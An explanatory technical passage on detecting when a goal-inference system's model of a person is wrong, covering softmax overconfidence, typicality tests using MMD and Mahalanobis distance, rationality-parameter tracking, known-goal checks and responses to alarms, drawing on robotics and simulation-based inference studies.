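The system's confidence is a poor guide to whether the simulations covered a person. A network that chooses among known goals usually ends with a softmax, which rescales its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose someone's movements have a probability of one in a million if they want A and one in a billion if they want B. Neither goal explains the movements, but rescaling still gives A a probability of 99.9%.

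*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm that helps its operator reach one of two known goals. When the arm followed the best path to a third goal, unknown to the robot, the probability of one known goal quickly rose to 1. A robot that shared control according to that probability would have taken over completely and headed for the wrong place. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects similar warnings from papers going back to 2016.

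Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from a posterior, is slower than a network, but once it has converged it gives the right answer for the assumed human model, even if that model is wrong. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesFlow 2* that a network given unfamiliar data can drift away from that answer. Its stated uncertainty may then not follow from any consistent use of Bayes' rule. Checking the network's calibration on simulated people would not reveal this, because those people come from the population it was trained on.

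### Typicality tests

A typicality test checks whether the behaviour resembles the training behaviour, without using the inferred goal. Much of the work on such tests comes from simulation-based inference, in which scientists train networks on simulated data to estimate a model's hidden quantities. Meta-learned goal inference uses the same procedure to estimate goals.

The simplest version needs no network. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, suggests plotting a few statistics of the simulated data and checking that the real data fall within their range. This can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, use summaries that the network has learned:

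1. Train. One network compresses each dataset into a short list of numbers, its summary, and another infers the hidden quantities from the summary. An extra term in the loss pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard bell-shaped distribution.
2. Set a threshold. Simulate many new datasets, measure how far their summaries are from a large reference set of simulated ones, and find the distance that only 5% exceed.
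3. Test. Summarise the real data, measure the same distance, and raise an alarm if it is above the threshold.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are summaries of real data, y and y′ are summaries of simulated data, and k measures similarity, from 1 for identical summaries down to almost 0 for distant ones. The formula adds the average similarity within the real data to the average similarity within the simulated data, then subtracts twice the average similarity between real and simulated data. The result is zero if the real and simulated data come from the same distribution. With a single real person, the first two terms are constants, so the result depends only on how similar that person is, on average, to the simulated people.

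Schmitt and colleagues tried the test on a model of quick decisions between two answers, in which evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold. The network estimates quantities such as the speed of this build-up from a person's reaction times. To imitate real lapses, the researchers replaced 10% of the simulated responses with fast guesses, very slow responses or a mixture of the two.

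| Responses | MMD of the summaries | Error in the network's posterior |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 10% slow responses | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| 10% mixture of both | 2.33 | 1.90 |

The MMD ranks the four cases in the same order as the error, so it is a useful warning. But the error in the last column is the distance between the network's answer and MCMC's answer under the same model, and that model does not allow for lapses. The experiment therefore shows that the test detects when a network is extrapolating badly, but not how wrong the model itself is about the person.

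These figures also compare 100 datasets at a time, whereas a helper has one user. In another experiment, on the spread of Covid-19, the researchers removed each of three parts of the simulator in turn and set the test to allow 5% false alarms. With a single series of case numbers, the test detected the three removals 99.8%, 79% and 63% of the time. With five series, it detected each of them almost every time. A helper could also wait for several episodes from its user, but because one person's episodes resemble each other, it would have to set the threshold using groups of episodes that each come from a single simulated person.

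The test can detect a mismatch only if the summaries keep the information that reveals it. When Schmitt and colleagues estimated two averages with a two-number summary, the test missed data with the wrong spread. A four-number summary revealed the problem but also made the network's estimates more sensitive to it. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) likewise warns that an observation can lie outside the simulated data while its summary lies inside. Goal-inference networks are vulnerable to this because their summaries keep what helped distinguish simulated people's goals. If pauses never revealed a goal in training, the summary may omit them, even though a real person's pauses would show confusion.

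Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, tested individuals on a large scale. They measured how far each person's summary s was from the average simulated summary μ, allowing for how much the simulated summaries vary and correlate (Σ is their covariance matrix):

D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

An alarm went off if D was higher than in 95% of simulated datasets. It went off for 1,502 of 15,000 people who had taken an online test of their implicit associations. Even with a perfect simulator, about 5% of people, or 750, would have set it off, so up to half of the alarms may have been false.

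Li and colleagues sent the flagged cases to slower methods. Reweighting the network's samples with the model's exact formula resolved 827 of them, and MCMC resolved another 554, leaving 121 unresolved. The analysis took about 11 hours, compared with an estimated 193 for running MCMC on everyone. This is an efficient way to correct the network's calculations for unusual people, but both slower methods assume the same model of how people decide, so they would not help with a person whom the model describes wrongly. The method in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) also corrects only data that exceed a detection threshold, so it left slight contamination uncorrected.

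### Tracking how well any goal explains the person

If a system has an explicit human model, it can check whether any known goal makes the person's actions reasonable. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this with the Boltzmann parameter β. Instead of fixing it, they update its probability along with the goal's after every action:

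new P(g, β) ∝ P(a | s; g, β) × old P(g, β)

They treat a low β as a sign that the model explains the person badly, whether or not the person is acting at random.

For example, suppose a robot's model contains two distant goals, one to the north and one to the east. A step straight towards a goal wastes no distance, a sideways step wastes 1 unit, and a step directly away wastes 2. The model allows β to be 3 or 0, and all four combinations of goal and β have equal prior probability. The person then steps west, towards a goal that is not in the model.

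| Goal | β | Probability of a step west | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 0.045 | 8% |
| East | 3 | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| North | 0 | 0.25 | 46% |
| East | 0 | 0.25 | 46% |

After the first step west, the probability of β = 0 rises from 50% to 91%, and the probability that the goal is north is only 54%. After a second step west, these probabilities are 98% and 51%. A robot with β fixed at 3 would assign north a probability of 95% after one step and 99.8% after two. If the person had instead walked north twice, the probability of β = 0 would have fallen to 13%.

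Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to simulated drones that had to cross the same room. One drone updated β, using about ten possible values and giving less weight to older observations so that it could detect when someone changed course. When β was low, its predictions of where the person might go were more spread out. Two other drones kept β fixed, at 0.05 and 10. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drones' model, the drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the other two. When people walked to an unknown goal, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster. The experiment shows that a falling β can improve predictions of movement. It does not show that a falling β reveals the missing goal, because the drones only had to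 keep out of the way.

Zurek and colleagues used β to decide how much to help. For each known goal, their robot estimates

β̂ = tk / (2 × extra cost)

where t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of directions in which the person can steer, and the extra cost is how much worse the person's path is than the best path to that goal. The person's share of control is 1/β̂ for the most likely goal, up to a maximum of 100%. After ten steps in two dimensions, an extra cost of 2 gives β̂ = 5 and leaves the person with 20% of the control. An extra cost of 20 gives β̂ = 0.5, and the person keeps full control.

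Eleven people tried this method with the simulated arm. When the task was missing from the robot's list, they worked less (p = 0.0005) and followed the intended path more closely (p = 0.005) than they did with an older method, which took over whenever the arm came near a known goal. When the task was on the list, the new method did no worse than the old one.

### Visible and silent failures

These tests find visible coverage failures, in which a person behaves in a way that would be odd for any simulated person, whatever their goal. The wasted key in the gem puzzle is an example if the observer expects full planning. In a silent coverage failure, the person's behaviour looks ordinary, but a simulated person who behaved that way would have had a different goal.

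The failure on Ben's five left turns would go undetected, because about 30% of all the simulated people turn left five times and his summary would look typical. Tracking β would make matters worse. If a wrong turn lowers the reward by 1, the simulated people's 90% reliability corresponds to β = 2.2. Five left turns in a row fit goal A better with a higher β, so the estimate of β would rise and the system would become more confident about the wrong goal.

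*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports the same result with real people. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop to a table. The robot could infer only how much they cared about moving efficiently, staying close to the table, and staying away from the laptop. Its alarm went off if the most likely β was below a threshold for every combination of these preferences. When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β and the correct inference. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot could not represent, β was low, as it should have been.

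The researchers then changed the starting position and asked people to protect their bodies again. Some of the paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with a high β that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took the shortest path around themselves, ignoring the laptop, and β stayed low. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence in the laptop explanation, but a robot that had watched only someone who avoided the laptop would have had no sign that this explanation was wrong.

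More observation can reveal some failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose a typicality test counts Ben's left turns at ten junctions. Only 1.3% of simulated people turn left between four and six times, so a test that allows 5% false alarms can flag anyone who does. It would flag Ben 66% of the time if he wants A and 56% if he wants B.

Sometimes no amount of observation is enough to recognise such a person. Someone who turned left 10% of the time when they wanted A and 90% of the time when they wanted B would look exactly like an ordinary person with the opposite goal, as the mirrored robot-arm demonstrators did.

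### Checks with known goals

Exposing a silent failure requires knowing the person's goal from a source other than their behaviour. The system can give the person a task with a stated goal, infer the goal from their behaviour alone, and score the inference. It then compares this score with its scores for simulated people given the same task.

Suppose Ben does two tasks of five junctions each, one with goal A and one with goal B. The network picks the goal to which it assigns the higher probability. It gets Ben's goal wrong 50% of the time when he wants A and 68% when he wants B, so there is an 84% chance that at least one of the two inferences is wrong. For an ordinary person, that chance is 1.7%. Two short tasks with known goals therefore detect Ben more reliably than ten junctions with an unknown goal. They would also almost always detect the person who turns the opposite way.

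Known goals can also calibrate the β alarm. Rescaling the rewards can cancel out a change in β, so β cannot be identified without a known reward for calibration (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). Bobu and colleagues fixed the scale of the rewards, then asked another 12 people to correct a particular aspect of the arm's movement, such as its height above the table or the angle of the cup. Because they had chosen the goal, they knew whether the robot could represent it. Estimates of β were significantly higher when it could (p = 0.0017). They used the two sets of estimates to convert each new β into a probability that the robot could represent the goal behind the correction.

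They tested the result with 12 more participants. When the robot could not represent what people were correcting, the version that estimated β ended up closer to the intended movement than one that learned from every correction (p = 0.001). When the robot could represent the corrections, the two versions did not differ detectably (p = 0.9991). This is good evidence for the calibrated alarm, although it was calibrated with different people from those who later relied on it. Scoring each new user individually would be a stricter check. Reddy et al. and Ghosal et al. already collect behaviour on known goals from the person they want to help, but they use it to fit the human model, not to decide whether to trust that model.

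Asking the person to confirm the inferred goal during normal use is an easier check. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) describes a robot system called CASPER that proposes an action and carries it out only after the user agrees. A system that asks only when it is unsure will never ask Ben, so it needs to ask some questions at random, whatever its confidence. If Ben's goals are equally often A and B, the network misreads about 59% of his five-junction tasks. A system that asks about 5% of tasks would take 34 tasks on average to discover a mistake, which is a good reason to ask more often at the start.

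Both checks have limits. People may act differently on a practice task than on their own work. A confirmation question works only if the person understands it and answers accurately. Someone who wants several things may also agree with an inferred goal that is only partly right.

### Responding to an alarm

A system that suspects a coverage failure can ask the person, act more cautiously, ignore the confusing input, hand back control, or collect data for retraining. The best choice depends partly on how often the alarm is false. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 users are unlike anyone in the simulated population, and a test detects 8 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It raises about 58 alarms, of which only 14% are correct. Suppose also that, without a response to the alarm, the system would misread everyone it correctly flags. If acting on a wrong goal does 1 unit of harm, asking a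 question does 0.1, and withdrawing help does 0.3, then asking is barely worthwhile and withdrawing help is not.

False alarms also accumulate. If the system repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on 20 separate tasks, an ordinary user has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. People may then stop reading the questions, which would make correct alarms less useful.

In Fisac and colleagues' experiment, a drone that was always cautious, with β fixed at 0.05, was about as safe and quick as the others when people walked straight to a known goal. But it did worse than the drone that updated β when people walked around the coffee spill, so constant caution did not replace detecting when the model was predicting people badly.

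Ignoring input that a system cannot explain keeps it from learning the wrong thing, but the person still doesn't get what they wanted. Participants in Bobu and colleagues' final study reported fewer unwanted changes when the robot discounted corrections it could not explain (p = 0.0046). They did not report that it understood them better or did the task more the way they wanted. Ignoring input would be a poor response for an assistant whose user is trying to stop it from doing something.

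Handing back control suits tasks that the person can manage alone. In Zurek and colleagues' study, users did about as well on tasks unfamiliar to the robot as they did without help, but they rated its help poorly. Their ratings improved only after they had given five demonstrations of each new task and the robot had learned it. Once the robot had learned to pour from a cup, its help also made pouring take less effort than it did without help.

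The robot should not learn a new goal if the person is pursuing a known goal in an unfamiliar way. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator could appear to be attempting something new, and the robot might then add the operator's erratic movements to its list of goals. Having the person pursue a goal the robot already knows can distinguish a new goal from unfamiliar behaviour. If β stays low during this check, the human model needs changing, and the designers should add people like this one to the simulated population.

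Designers can also add random errors to the simulated behaviour before retraining, which Kühmichel and colleagues describe as trading some accuracy on ordinary data for robustness. But if the new recordings come only from people who set off an alarm, they will contain no silent failures. To find people like Ben, designers also need recordings with known goals from a random sample of users, including those the system seemed to understand.
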